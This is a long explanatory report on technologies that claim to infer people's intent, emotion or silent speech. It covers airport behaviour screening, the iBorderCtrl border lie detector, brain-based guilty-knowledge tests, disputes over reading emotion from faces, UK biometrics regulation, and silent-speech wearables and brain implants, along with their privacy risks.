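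EPIC and three women filed the July suit in San Diego on the 24th. The women had belonged to Global Entry, a CBP programme that speeds pre-approved travellers through border checks, and lost their membership after observing immigration agents. One of the three, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, had followed a Border Patrol agent by car. According to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), the agent got out and told her he had "facial recognition" and that his body camera was on. CBP revoked her membership three days later.

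The plaintiffs allege that the connection is the Automated Targeting System, a large DHS database that CBP uses to monitor Global Entry members continuously. DHS also stores photographs from the local police app there. CBP denies punishing anyone for protected speech. It told States Newsroom that members can ask for a review, and that it revokes memberships for reasons such as criminal charges, customs violations or "inability to demonstrate low-risk traveler status". That last reason is broad enough to cover almost anyone an agent has reported.

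The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial but not weak. Michael Khalili, a Minneapolis observer, lost his Global Entry status one day after officers photographed him and his car, and got it back after a journalist asked about it. State records show that police and other agencies had looked him up twice before he began observing, and 55 times since March 2026. He joined the advocacy group Common Cause in a broader suit, filed in Washington in September, that asks a judge to stop federal agencies from intimidating observers nationwide. Michigan Public reported both his experience and the suit in *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). In October, court records from the Maine case showed that ICE's data on its subjects can feed into CBP's border screening (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*,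 2026). The records show how a street encounter could lead to a travel penalty, but not that officials penalized these plaintiffs this way.

EPIC's strongest legal argument may rest on a clause of the Privacy Act that forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest. The clause has an exception for records within the scope of "an authorized law enforcement activity", so the argument depends largely on whether a court accepts that watching immigration agents gave DHS something to investigate. The Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so most of the people ICE is trying to deport cannot rely on it.

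By early December 2026, no final ruling on the scans had been reported in any of these cases. If EPIC wins everything it has asked for, DHS will have to stop keeping records on peaceful observers, but ICE could go on scanning other people in the street. Bills in Congress would go further by restricting or banning the agencies' use of face recognition.

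## Screening travellers and suspects for hidden intent

The Department of Homeland Security was trying to detect bad intentions years before its agents scanned faces in Minneapolis. Its airport security agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), trained officers to pick out dangerous passengers by their behaviour. European researchers later tried something similar with webcams, and police in India and Dubai have put electrodes on suspects' scalps to find out what they know. In each case officials could already identify the person and wanted to learn what the person was hiding.

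### SPOT: watching passengers at American airports

Under the TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, using a checklist that assigned points to each sign. Passengers who scored enough points were questioned and searched, and the police were called for those who scored higher. The programme drew partly on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that fleeting facial movements reveal emotions people try to conceal.

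The TSA began deploying SPOT in the 2007 fiscal year and had spent about $900 million on it by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Aviation Security* (2013). GAO reviewed four meta-analyses that pooled the results of more than 400 studies from 60 years. People who judged deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time, about the same as or slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in one of the best-known meta-analyses of deception detection, found that people recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

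The department had run a validation study in 2011, but the auditors concluded that unreliable data and other flaws kept the study from showing that the signs worked. Of the 25 SPOT officers they interviewed, 21 said that some signs were subjective. Officers at some airports also referred passengers far more often than officers at others, which suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing. The auditors recommended limiting the programme's funding, and the department disagreed.

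Many innocent people are nervous around officials who can stop them from flying, as Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* pointed out. This weakens an objection SPOT's defenders can make, that most deception experiments use volunteers with little to lose, while a hijacker might show more strain. The same article quotes the auditors on a 2008 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON found no scientific evidence that physiological signs of fear or nervousness can be used to infer "future behavior or intent". This lack of evidence was a bigger problem for SPOT than the 54% figure, because an officer who correctly spots fear still has to guess its cause.

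According to an earlier audit, from 2010, about 2 billion passengers boarded at airports with SPOT between 2004 and 2008. Officers sent about 152,000 of them for extra screening and referred about 14,000 to the police, who arrested about 1,100. The most common reason for arrest, at 39%, was immigration status. At least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through these airports, although it is unclear whether SPOT officers observed any of them. The government had justified SPOT as a defence against terrorism, but in practice it worked more as a small and expensive form of immigration enforcement.

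The TSA later cut its list to 36 signs. In 2017 the auditors found that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then it had started moving its specialist officers into ordinary screening jobs.

### iBorderCtrl: a lie detector for the European border

The EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would upload their documents at home, then sit in front of a webcam while an animated border guard asked questions such as what they had packed. Software called Silent Talker, developed in Manchester, tracked tiny movements of the face and eyes, and neural networks classified the answers as truthful or deceptive based on those movements. A human guard at the border would see a risk estimate and make the final decision.

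The designers argued that border guards do not have time for the long conversation a human interviewer needs to judge whether someone is lying. Software could take a few minutes of the traveller's time before the journey and add nothing to the queue. According to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, the project also planned to combine "biometric verification", document checks, deception detection and risk assessment in a single system. A government that bought such a system for faster identity checks would also get a lie detector.

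The Manchester researchers tested the lie detector on 32 people and reported 75% accuracy, according to The Intercept (2019). They acknowledged that the group had fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans. The sample was also too small for a precise estimate. If the software classified 24 of 32 people correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%, even for people like the volunteers.

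Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described a later study with Silent Talker that used videos of 100 volunteers, half of whom the researchers had told to lie about the contents of a suitcase. The team extracted some 262,000 measurements from the recordings, which gave the neural network more data but no more liars to learn from. The volunteers were also acting out a script and had nothing at stake. The software may therefore have learned to distinguish people who are inventing answers from people who are not, but neither group resembles frightened asylum seekers who are telling the truth.

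Silent Talker's developers said that their method needed no psychological theory of why the facial movements occur. They therefore do not have to defend a view of what facial expressions mean, but the method is supported only by its test results, which came from small groups of volunteers pretending to be travellers.

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of the answers as lies. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it does show how hard it would be for a traveller to contest a result, since no document can prove that a facial movement was innocent.

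Outsiders had trouble checking the project because much of its paperwork was secret. Researchers at the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, obtained hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the documents and went to court when it withheld much of the material. DeBandt's *Breyer Case* describes the dispute, in which the main question was whether an overriding public interest required disclosure. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to reconsider releasing the parts that were not commercially sensitive, but could withhold the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023.

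The judgment lets companies keep much of the relevant material private during research, when a design is easiest to change. The project's supporters could say that it was only research with volunteers, and that no government had put the system into service. The EU has since banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, though not at borders.

### Why an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people

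Suppose that one traveller in 100,000 is a threat, and that iBorderCtrl or SPOT had worked far better than it did, flagging 90% of the travellers who are threats and clearing 90% of those who are not.

If 10 out of a million travellers are threats, a test that is 90% accurate for both threats and innocent travellers would flag nine of the threats. It would also flag 10% of the 999,990 innocent travellers, which is 99,999 people. A flagged traveller would therefore have less than a one in 11,000 chance of being a threat.

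The reason is that innocent travellers vastly outnumber the others, so a small error rate among them produces far more people than a high success rate among a handful of threats. In general, if *p* is the share of travellers who are threats and *a* is the accuracy in both directions, then the number of innocent people flagged for each true case is (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / (*p* × *a*). With one threat in 100,000 travellers, this gives:

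| Accuracy in both directions | Innocent people flagged for each threat found |
|---|---|
| 75% | 33,333 |
| 90% | 11,111 |
| 99% | 1,010 |
| 99.9% | 100 |

Defenders of screening reply that a flag leads only to a second check, and that a few extra questions are justified if they stop an attack. The arithmetic partly supports them. If a second test is also 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the number of innocent people flagged per threat detected falls from 11,111 to about 1,235. However, two tests that both pick up nervousness will make many of the same mistakes, because an anxious traveller is likely to fail both. Checking innocent people also leaves security staff less time for other work.

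The ratio is much better when the group is small and probably includes a guilty person. If one of 10 suspects committed a crime, the same 90% test flags on average one innocent person for every culprit it finds. This is still a poor basis for a conviction, but it could help a detective decide whom to investigate first, even though the test would be useless at an airport. Police have tried brain-based tests in criminal investigations.

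### Testing suspects' brains for guilty knowledge

EEG can sometimes show that a person recognises something, but it cannot detect a lie. Examiners use this in a "concealed information test", which requires a detail that only the police and the culprit know, for instance that the murder weapon was a hammer. The suspect repeatedly sees the word "hammer" on a screen among other possible weapons, such as a knife and a rope. The hammer is just another item to an innocent person, but the culprit recognises it. Because it is rare and meaningful to the culprit, it tends to produce a larger P300, a rise in voltage that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after the item appears.

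A single P300 is hard to see among the brain's other electrical activity, so software averages the responses to many presentations and compares the average for the hammer with those for the other weapons. Examiners often check that the suspect is paying attention by adding a "target" item that requires pressing a different button.

Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin (1991) tested the idea on 20 volunteers who had taken part in a mock espionage exercise. They classified 87.5% of cases correctly and reached no conclusion in the rest. But their volunteers had learned the details thoroughly, whereas a real offender may have been drunk, panicked or not looking. People can also beat the test. J. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues (2004) taught participants to respond secretly to the irrelevant items, for example by wiggling a toe, which made those items meaningful too. In one experiment, this cut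 the detection rate from 82% to 18%.

Even a perfect recognition test could not establish guilt, because it would not show how the person acquired the memory. A witness would recognise the hammer used in a crime, and so would an innocent suspect whom a detective had already asked about it.

Recognition can sometimes be a clue to intention. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2011) had students plan a mock terrorist attack and then tested them on details such as its location. When the researchers knew the plan, they identified all 12 planners and accused no one in the control group. When they did not know the plan and had to test possible details, they identified 10 of the 12. These are good results for a laboratory, but the planners had just studied the plan and had no reason to resist. An airport could use the test this way only if it had a fairly short list of plots to ask about.

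#### India and the *Selvi* judgment

Indian police adopted a more ambitious method, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS). The suspect sits silently, wearing electrodes, and listens to statements such as "I bought the arsenic". The developer of BEOS, the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan, claimed that its software could distinguish the memory of doing something from knowledge of it. This is a much stronger claim than the P300 research supports, though if true it would solve the problem of the innocent witness.

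In June 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé, and the judge cited her BEOS results as evidence that she had experienced the crime. Later that year a committee led by the director of India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences called the method unscientific and advised against using it in court. The Bombay High Court then released Sharma on bail while she appealed.

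In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, decided on 5 May 2010, the Supreme Court of India ruled on compelled brain tests, polygraphs and "truth serum" interviews. Indian police may take a suspect's fingerprints by force, because a fingerprint does not convey what the suspect knows. The judges held that the result of a brain test does convey this, even if the person says nothing, and so falls under the constitutional right against self-incrimination. They also held that forcing someone to take such a test violates personal liberty, including mental privacy. The judgment thus drew a legal line between identifying a person and inferring what type of person they are, and gave stronger protection against the latter.

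*Selvi* allows testing if the suspect consents before a magistrate after access to a lawyer. The results are not admissible as evidence, because the person cannot consciously control the responses. But courts may admit things that police discover with the help of a voluntary test, such as a buried weapon, so police still have a reason to ask for tests. In 2020 federal investigators took four men accused in the Hathras rape and killing for BEOS and polygraph tests. Someone in custody may find it hard to refuse, since refusal can look like guilt.

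The Supreme Court kept to the rule in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), when it overturned a High Court order that had accepted a police plan to give truth serum to everyone accused in a case. A defendant can raise *Selvi* at trial without a regulator's help, but a traveller flagged by a border algorithm may never learn of the score.

#### Dubai

In early 2021 Gulf News reported that Dubai police had used a P300 test to investigate the murder of a worker at a warehouse. Specialists showed other workers images connected with the crime, and one man's brain responses suggested that he recognised the murder weapon. Police said he then confessed.

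A workplace killing with few suspects is close to the best case for the method, according to the base-rate calculation. But the account came from the police, and a confession is weak confirmation if an officer has already told the suspect that his brain responses implicated him, since an innocent person might also confess. Judging how well the test works in Dubai would require knowing how many people were tested and how many were wrongly identified.

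### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

SPOT and many commercial emotion recognition products are based on the idea that particular facial movements reliably go with particular emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, challenged this idea. The five came from different scientific camps and agreed on three criteria. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and rarely when they are not (specificity), and both patterns would have to hold across situations and cultures (generalisability).

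Adults in Western cities scowl perhaps 30% of the time when they are angry, which is more often than chance would predict but means they usually do something else. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Barrett and colleagues concluded that software can detect a scowl but cannot justifiably infer anger from it alone.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the traditional research had looked for six emotions with six fixed faces, and that its failures were due more to this narrow scheme than to a lack of information in expressions. People express many more emotions, often blended, and use the voice and body as well as the face. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen and other colleagues used a neural network to analyse 6 million online videos from 144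 countries. They reported that certain expressions tend to accompany certain situations, such as weddings or sports, and that about 70% of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world.

Barrett replied that the network learned from expressions labelled by English-speaking raters in India, so it may have reproduced their assumptions about what faces mean. The videos also had no record of what anyone in them felt, a limitation that matters most for security uses. The 2021 study gives good evidence that facial expressions and situations are related on average across millions of people, but judgments about any one of them could still often be wrong.

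The two camps disagree about how much information a face contains, and neither has shown that a face reveals what a person plans to do. To infer intent, an officer has to infer an emotion from a movement, a cause from the emotion, and a future act from the cause. If each inference were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about half the time.

### The British government's plan for "inferential" technology

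British ministers have considered whether the law should treat such tools separately. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, opened a public consultation on police facial recognition and similar technologies. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) described the existing law as a patchwork and proposed clearer rules that would let police use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale".

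The consultation asked whether the new law should also cover "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. British data protection law, like some others, counts measurements as biometric data only if they identify someone, so rules written for biometrics alone could miss these tools. The Home Office gave three examples of what the tools are meant to detect: a person being untruthful in a polygraph test, a person who has collapsed, and a person pacing at a known suicide spot.

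These examples have little in common scientifically. A camera can show that someone has collapsed, and an officer who arrives can confirm it. Pacing is also visible, but the suicidal intent behind it is a guess, though a mistaken alert might lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary conversation. Untruthfulness is not visible, yet a single rule for "inferential" tools would put a lie detector in the same category as a fall detector.

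The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted the new law to cover these tools and specify when police may use them. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) called emotion analysis high-risk and its methods "highly contested". It cited a survey in which 40% of people were uncomfortable with predictions about them based on their behaviour, and 40% with predictions about their emotions. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) also asked for a law covering tools that profile people or infer information about them.

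The government had promised a response within 12 weeks of the consultation's close in February, but did not publish it until 4 November 2026. It had received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers committed to a statute on "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" and an independent oversight body. The original proposal covered only law enforcement organisations, but the planned framework extends to other public bodies. It will give authorised users "specific powers" as well as obligations, so it could regulate more users while also giving them firmer legal grounds for using the technology.

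The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also promised independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. Testing for bias is not enough for a lie detector, because one that was equally inaccurate for every group would pass. The government's response also says that systems should rest on sound science. If enforced, that standard would be much harder for emotion recognition to meet than for face matching.

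The announcement of 4 November cited arrests made through facial recognition to support the plans, including 173 from a pilot in Croydon, south London. It referred to "current and future technologies" but did not mention tools that infer emotion or intent. The arrests are evidence that cameras can find people on a watchlist, but not that they can tell what a stranger is planning.

William Webster, who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether each technology works and is acceptable. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) also calls it essential that Parliament be able to add other technologies later. The rules will come in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament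 when Webster made the statement on 17 November. Webster told O'Sullivan, in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (2026), that Scotland could be left without an equivalent law. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

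## Silent speech: what sensors on the face and neck reveal

A silent speech interface recognises words a person forms without making a sound, so that someone can dictate a message on a crowded train or put a question to an AI assistant during a meeting. Researchers also hope to use it to restore speech to people who have lost it, for example after surgery for cancer of the larynx. The device monitors many of the same muscles that airport officers and border researchers studied for signs of what travellers might be hiding, but it does so at the wearer's request. The signals contain more than words, however, and a company that collects them for dictation could later analyse them for something else.

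### Recording muscles with electrodes

When a person forms a word, even silently, muscles in the face, jaw and throat produce small voltages as they contract. EMG electrodes on the skin record these voltages, and a neural network learns which patterns go with which words.

*AlterEgo* (Kapur, Kapur and Maes, 2018) presented an early wearable system for transcribing silent speech, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT News' *Computer system transcribes words users “speak silently”*, the researchers first had people silently repeat the same words with 16 electrodes in varying positions, and found seven positions where the signals reliably distinguished the words. They then trained a neural network for each task, such as arithmetic or reporting chess moves, with a vocabulary of about 20 words. To adapt a network to a new wearer, they retrained only its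 last two layers.

In the main test, ten people each spent about 15 minutes adapting the arithmetic task to their own signals and another 90 minutes using it. The system got about 92% of words right. Guessing among 20 words would be right about 5% of the time, so the signals clearly carried information. Dictation is much harder because the user can say anything. More recent tests with small vocabularies give similar figures. *Soft Active Electromyography Interface for Machine Learning-Enabled Silent Speech Recognition* (2026) reports 92.1% accuracy for 30 words and three people.

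For unrestricted English, researchers measure a system's accuracy by its word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*. *N* is the number of words the person said, *S* is how many of them the system replaced with other words, *D* is how many it missed, and *I* is how many extra words it added. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

The standard test uses about 20 hours of recordings from one English speaker who wore eight electrodes. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) lists the main results. The best system in 2022 had a word error rate of 28.8% on the silent recordings, and in 2024 Tyler Benster and colleagues cut this to 12.2%. Their error rate was 3.7% when the speaker talked aloud, so silent speech is considerably harder to read.

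The main published results of 2025 and 2026 did not beat 12.2%. *PhonoBridge* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an error rate of 24.77% on the standard silent recordings. It gave the previous best as 28.27% and left out Benster's result. Its system first turns the muscle signals into phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, and gets 13.65% of them wrong. A large language model then turns the phonemes into a sentence. Training this model only on correct phonemes gave an error rate of 66.53%. Adding phonemes with the kinds of mistakes the first stage makes reduced it to 24.77%.

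Other teams used different recordings, so their results are not directly comparable. *emg2speech* (2025) reports an error rate of 62%. Madishetty reached 18.53% with a healthy speaker talking aloud, and warned that the system might not work as well for anyone else. Madishetty also found that adding a language model stopped helping at about this error rate, because the right words were often missing from the first stage's output.

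Language models can also make errors harder to spot, because they tend to write fluent sentences even when the words are wrong. Qiu and colleagues' system, for example, wrote "shouting" where the original text had "shooting". Such an error is a nuisance in a dictated email, but if a system wrote "shooting" instead of "shouting" in a stored record, police who read it later could mistake it for a threat.

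### Reading the face with lasers and radio waves

Electrodes have to touch the face, which makes them awkward for everyday use. The Israeli company Q.ai developed an optical method that works without contact. Its patents include *Facial movements wake up wearable* (2024) and a European one by Maizels, Barliya and colleagues (2026), *Detection of Silent Speech*. The method has four steps:

1. A small unit on an earphone or a pair of glasses shines laser beams onto several spots on the cheek.
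2. The rough surface of the skin scatters each beam into a grainy pattern called speckle, which changes when the skin moves, even if the movement is too small to see.
3. A sensor photographs the spots, for example 100 to 200 times a second, and software reduces each spot to one number per frame, such as its average brightness.
4. A neural network, typically on the wearer's phone, turns the sequences of numbers into words.

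Q.ai's engineers wrote that they had gathered several thousand hours of recordings to train the network. There appears to be no public test of its accuracy.

Radio waves offer another way to avoid electrodes, and Tacit, a San Francisco company, uses them in its silent speech headphones. In *Chasing silent speech*, co-founder Guy Wilson (2026) described four years of work on EMG face patches before the switch to radio. According to Tacit's *The world’s first headphones with silent speech*, sensors in each ear cup pick up lip, tongue and jaw movements. Radio waves can pass through skin and muscle, so they can reveal tongue movements that a camera would miss.

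Systems can also use inaudible sound to recognize silent speech. *Synthesizing Ultrasonic Echo Profiles from Text for Open-Vocabulary Silent Speech Recognition* (2026) cites an error rate of 26.3% for an earlier system that bounced ultrasound off the face from an eyeglass frame. This is close to Qiu and colleagues' result with electrodes, although the recordings were different.

### Products from AlterEgo, Apple, Meta and Tacit

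Arnav Kapur, who led the MIT project, co-founded the company AlterEgo to sell a wearable based on it. UploadVR's *Alterego's 'Silent Speech' Could Be The Answer To Dictating Text In Public* reports that the company advertised the device as "near-telepathic" and that experts criticised it for misrepresenting a muscle sensor as a brain-computer interface. At the time of that report, AlterEgo had not given a price or release date.

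Apple bought Q.ai in January 2026 for an undisclosed price. The Financial Times put it at close to $2 billion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements*), while Reuters' sources put it at about $1.6 billion. Q.ai had never shipped a consumer product (Entrepreneur, *Apple’s $2 Billion Startup Acquisition Is Its Biggest Since Beats*). Apple has not explained how it will use the technology, but said that Q.ai had worked on helping devices understand whispered speech and on improving sound in difficult environments. One of Q.ai's founders, Aviad Maizels, also co-founded the company that Apple acquired to develop Face ID, which identifies phone owners by their faces.

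Meta sells an EMG wristband with its smart glasses. The wristband senses the muscles that move the fingers, so people can control a device with small hand movements, but it does not read speech. Meta has also sought a patent on glasses with EMG electrodes and motion sensors that would read mouthed and barely formed words, according to GreyB's *Meta Smart Glasses Patent Could Let You Use Them without Saying a Word*. A patent filing does not mean Meta plans to sell such glasses.

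Tacit, which Benster runs, announced its headphones on 1 December 2026. They cost $499 and should ship in autumn 2027, according to Thesis9's *How Do Tacit’s Silent Speech Headphones Work?* (2026). The company says it has trained its models on more than 80,000 hours of speech data from thousands of people, about 4,000 times as much as the standard EMG recordings. Published research may therefore understate what companies can now do. However, Tacit has not released accuracy figures for the product, and no independent reviewer has tested it. Another start-up, Subvocal, is taking orders for radar glasses that it expects to ship in early 2027.

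### Do the devices read only deliberate words?

AlterEgo's creators wrote in *AlterEgo*, a question-and-answer page from the MIT Media Lab, that the device cannot read minds. They said it has no access to brain activity and detects only words that people "intentionally and silently" voice. Tacit likewise says its headphones pick up only words the wearer deliberately forms with the mouth.

The first part of this claim is sound. A face sensor can't record a thought that never reaches the muscles, whereas some brain implants can pick up inner speech before it gets that far. The second part is weaker, because people also use their speech muscles without meaning to communicate. The same MIT page explains that people learning to read voice the words silently and have to unlearn the habit to read faster. Some adults never fully lose it. *These muscle-reading wearables let you use voice input without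 speaking a word* (Schenck, 2026) suggested that people who mouth words while proofreading might be ideal customers for Subvocal's glasses, but they might also be the most likely to dictate something by accident.

In *Orofacial electromyographic correlates of induced verbal rumination* (2017), Ladislas Nalborczyk and colleagues prompted volunteers to dwell on negative thoughts and found more electrical activity in their lip and forehead muscles than when they were relaxed. In *Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?* (2020), the team asked people to say nonsense words aloud and in their heads. Software could use the muscle signals to tell two types of nonsense word apart when people said them aloud, but not when they said them in their heads, except perhaps in two participants.

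These results suggest that a sensor might detect that someone is talking to themselves but not what they are saying. The results do not rule out better decoding, since today's companies have far more data and different sensors. Mouthing words while reading also probably produces stronger signals than purely inner speech.

Nobody appears to have published how often a commercial device turns unintended movements into text. The 92% figure for AlterEgo doesn't measure this, because the participants were trying to use the system. To test it, researchers could have people wear an active device for a day while they read, listen and think, then count the words it produces when they don't mean to dictate.

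Q.ai's patents also describe the muscle signals more broadly than the makers' assurances do. In the 2024 patent, its engineers wrote that people can articulate words even when they only imagine saying them with their mouths closed. They also proposed detecting an intention to speak "even before such speech ever occurred". In June 2025, Q.ai gained a patent on acting on such an intention, according to Patent Leaderboard, a site that lists patents by inventor. An intention to speak is much narrower than the hostile intent that SPOT officers looked for, and it is easier to check because whether the person speaks is usually clear a moment later.

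Another Q.ai patent covers a minimum strength that a movement must reach before it is interpreted, according to the patent database TREA. Such a threshold could help filter out faint, unintended speech. But if it is a software setting, the company could lower it and capture more of that speech.

### Identity, health and emotion in the same signal

*Interpreting Facial Skin Movements from Light Reflections* (Wexler, 2025), a Q.ai patent application, gives the clearest sign of what else the signals might reveal. It covers using skin movements to determine what someone is saying and who they are, as well as their emotional state, heart rate and breathing rate. Companies often patent ideas they never build, so the application does not show that Q.ai could do all this or that Apple intends to. Other research makes some of these uses much more plausible than others.

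*Identity.* Q.ai has patents on identifying a user from facial skin movements and on repeatedly checking that the same person is still wearing the device (Maizels, Wexler and Barliya, 2024). The radar system in *Behaviors Speak More* recognises people by how their faces move as they read words. The evidence that EMG can identify people is less direct. AlterEgo's designers had to adapt their network to each wearer, which suggests that muscle signals differ between people, but some of the difference may come from electrode placement.

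*Heart rate and breathing.* Maizels and colleagues noted in the European patent that researchers had already measured pulse pressure and other vital signs from laser speckle on skin. Radio signals can also reveal heart and breathing rates. In one experiment, researchers bounced radio signals off people watching videos and inferred their emotions from these rates, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Scientists propose new way to detect emotions using wireless signals*. The experiment does not show that Tacit's headphones could do the same, because they use weaker signals in a different position.

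Elizabeth Torres and Mona Elsayed proposed measuring pain by tracking rapid facial movements too small to see (Rutgers, *Tracking Tiny Facial Movements Could Offer a New Way to Measure Pain*). This could help patients who cannot describe their pain, but insurers might also want the measurements.

Facial EMG can detect muscle activity even when people try to suppress an expression, according to Washington State University's *Facial Electromyography (EMG)*. This makes it more sensitive than a camera, but Barrett and colleagues' objection to inferring anger from a visible scowl also applies to a suppressed one.

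In *An Introduction to Silent Paralinguistics*, Ren, Pistrosch and colleagues (2025) proposed a field that would use silent-speech signals to infer emotion, age, gender, personality and sleepiness. Their main reason is a good one, since a person who speaks through a synthetic voice may want it to sound like them and express how they feel. But they also argued that AI assistants need this information to understand users better. They listed many studies of emotion recognition from facial EMG, but knew of no published work on drawing these inferences from silent speech.

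An earphone bought for dictation could start to estimate the wearer's mood or pulse, which would be function creep through a new inference from the same signal. Not every American neural data law covers signals from muscles. There is already commercial interest in such data. The founders of Emteq, which made a virtual reality headset that infers emotions partly from facial EMG, saw uses for it in media, marketing and gaming, according to Medical Technology's *Virtual reality*.

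### What technical safeguards can and cannot block

Engineers can limit these uses in several ways, but a later software update could undo most of the limits.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves possible | Could an update reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | The company, or anyone who gets into its servers, obtaining the signals | The device inferring mood or health and sending the result | Yes |
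| Discarding raw signals | New analysis of old recordings | Analysis before deletion, or storage of the results | Yes, but it could not recover deleted signals |
| Sending only confirmed text | Unintended words leaving the device | Storage of the confirmed text, and other analysis on the device | Yes |
| A switch that cuts power to the sensors | All sensing while it is off | Any use of the signals while it is on | No |

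Q.ai's 2024 patent allows the earpiece to do all the processing or share it with a phone. But the patent also describes a server that collects signals from customers' devices to improve the neural network, then sends updated settings back to their phones. A company could therefore keep everyday decoding local and still build up a large collection of facial signals. Tacit has not yet published privacy terms for its headphones, so it is unclear whether it will decode speech on the headphones, on the paired phone or computer, or on its own servers.

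Discarding raw signals helps most if "raw" is defined broadly. Q.ai's software reduces each laser spot to a series of brightness values, which takes up much less space than the images. If a company deleted the images but kept the values, it would still have a record of how the skin moved, perhaps including the pulse. Companies have a reason to keep data because more examples can make their systems more accurate. Kapur expected AlterEgo to improve with training data from ordinary use.

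Asking wearers to confirm each message would catch many accidental transcriptions, but it would slow wearers down, and they might soon approve messages without reading them. Confirmation would also do little to stop other inferences if the device could send a mood score separately from the text.

A physical switch is the strongest of these protections, provided it cuts the power. The button in Q.ai's patent may only switch the device from an idle mode to an active one, and in idle mode the sensor still photographs the cheek, for example 20 times a second, to detect signs that the wearer is about to speak. The patent also allows the device to wake up automatically, for instance when the wearer blinks or slightly opens their mouth. Tacit says its headphones are not always sensing and users can turn silent speech off at any time, but it has not made clear whether this cuts power to the sensors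 or only stops the software from producing text.

Outsiders could check some of these promises. Laser and radio sensors emit light or radio waves, so a researcher with the right equipment could test whether the emissions stop when the wearer turns the sensors off. EMG electrodes only receive signals, so it is harder to tell from outside whether they are recording.

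## Brain implants and headsets: what can be decoded and who keeps the data

Electrodes in the brain, unlike a sensor on the face, can record activity that never leads to movement. Journalists often call this "mind reading", a term that covers three different abilities. Implants can turn attempted speech, which a person is physically trying to produce, into text fairly accurately. They can also decode inner speech, which a person only imagines, but with more errors and mostly when the person cooperates. Predicting a decision before someone is aware of making it has usually worked only slightly better than guessing.

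### Attempted speech

When people with paralysis try to speak, the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still produces distinct patterns of activity for different sounds. Surgeons can implant electrodes there to record the patterns, which a neural network learns to match to sounds or words.

In 2021, David Moses and colleagues decoded a paralysed person's attempts to speak with a median word error rate of 25.6%, using a 50-word vocabulary (cited in Jayalath and Parker Jones, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, 2026). By 2023 another team had reached 79 words a minute (cited in Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, 2025). *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (The Next Web, 2026) mentions a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles,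 who works full time using an implant that decodes his attempted speech almost perfectly.

Fewer than 100 people worldwide have an implant of this kind, according to *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Nobody could use these implants for mass surveillance, since each requires brain surgery and hours of training with a willing user. The risk is to the users, because a device they accepted in order to speak might also transcribe words they meant to keep private.

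### Inner speech, and a password to lock the decoder

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues investigated this risk with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. One of the four could move only his eyes, and the others could make sounds that strangers could not understand.

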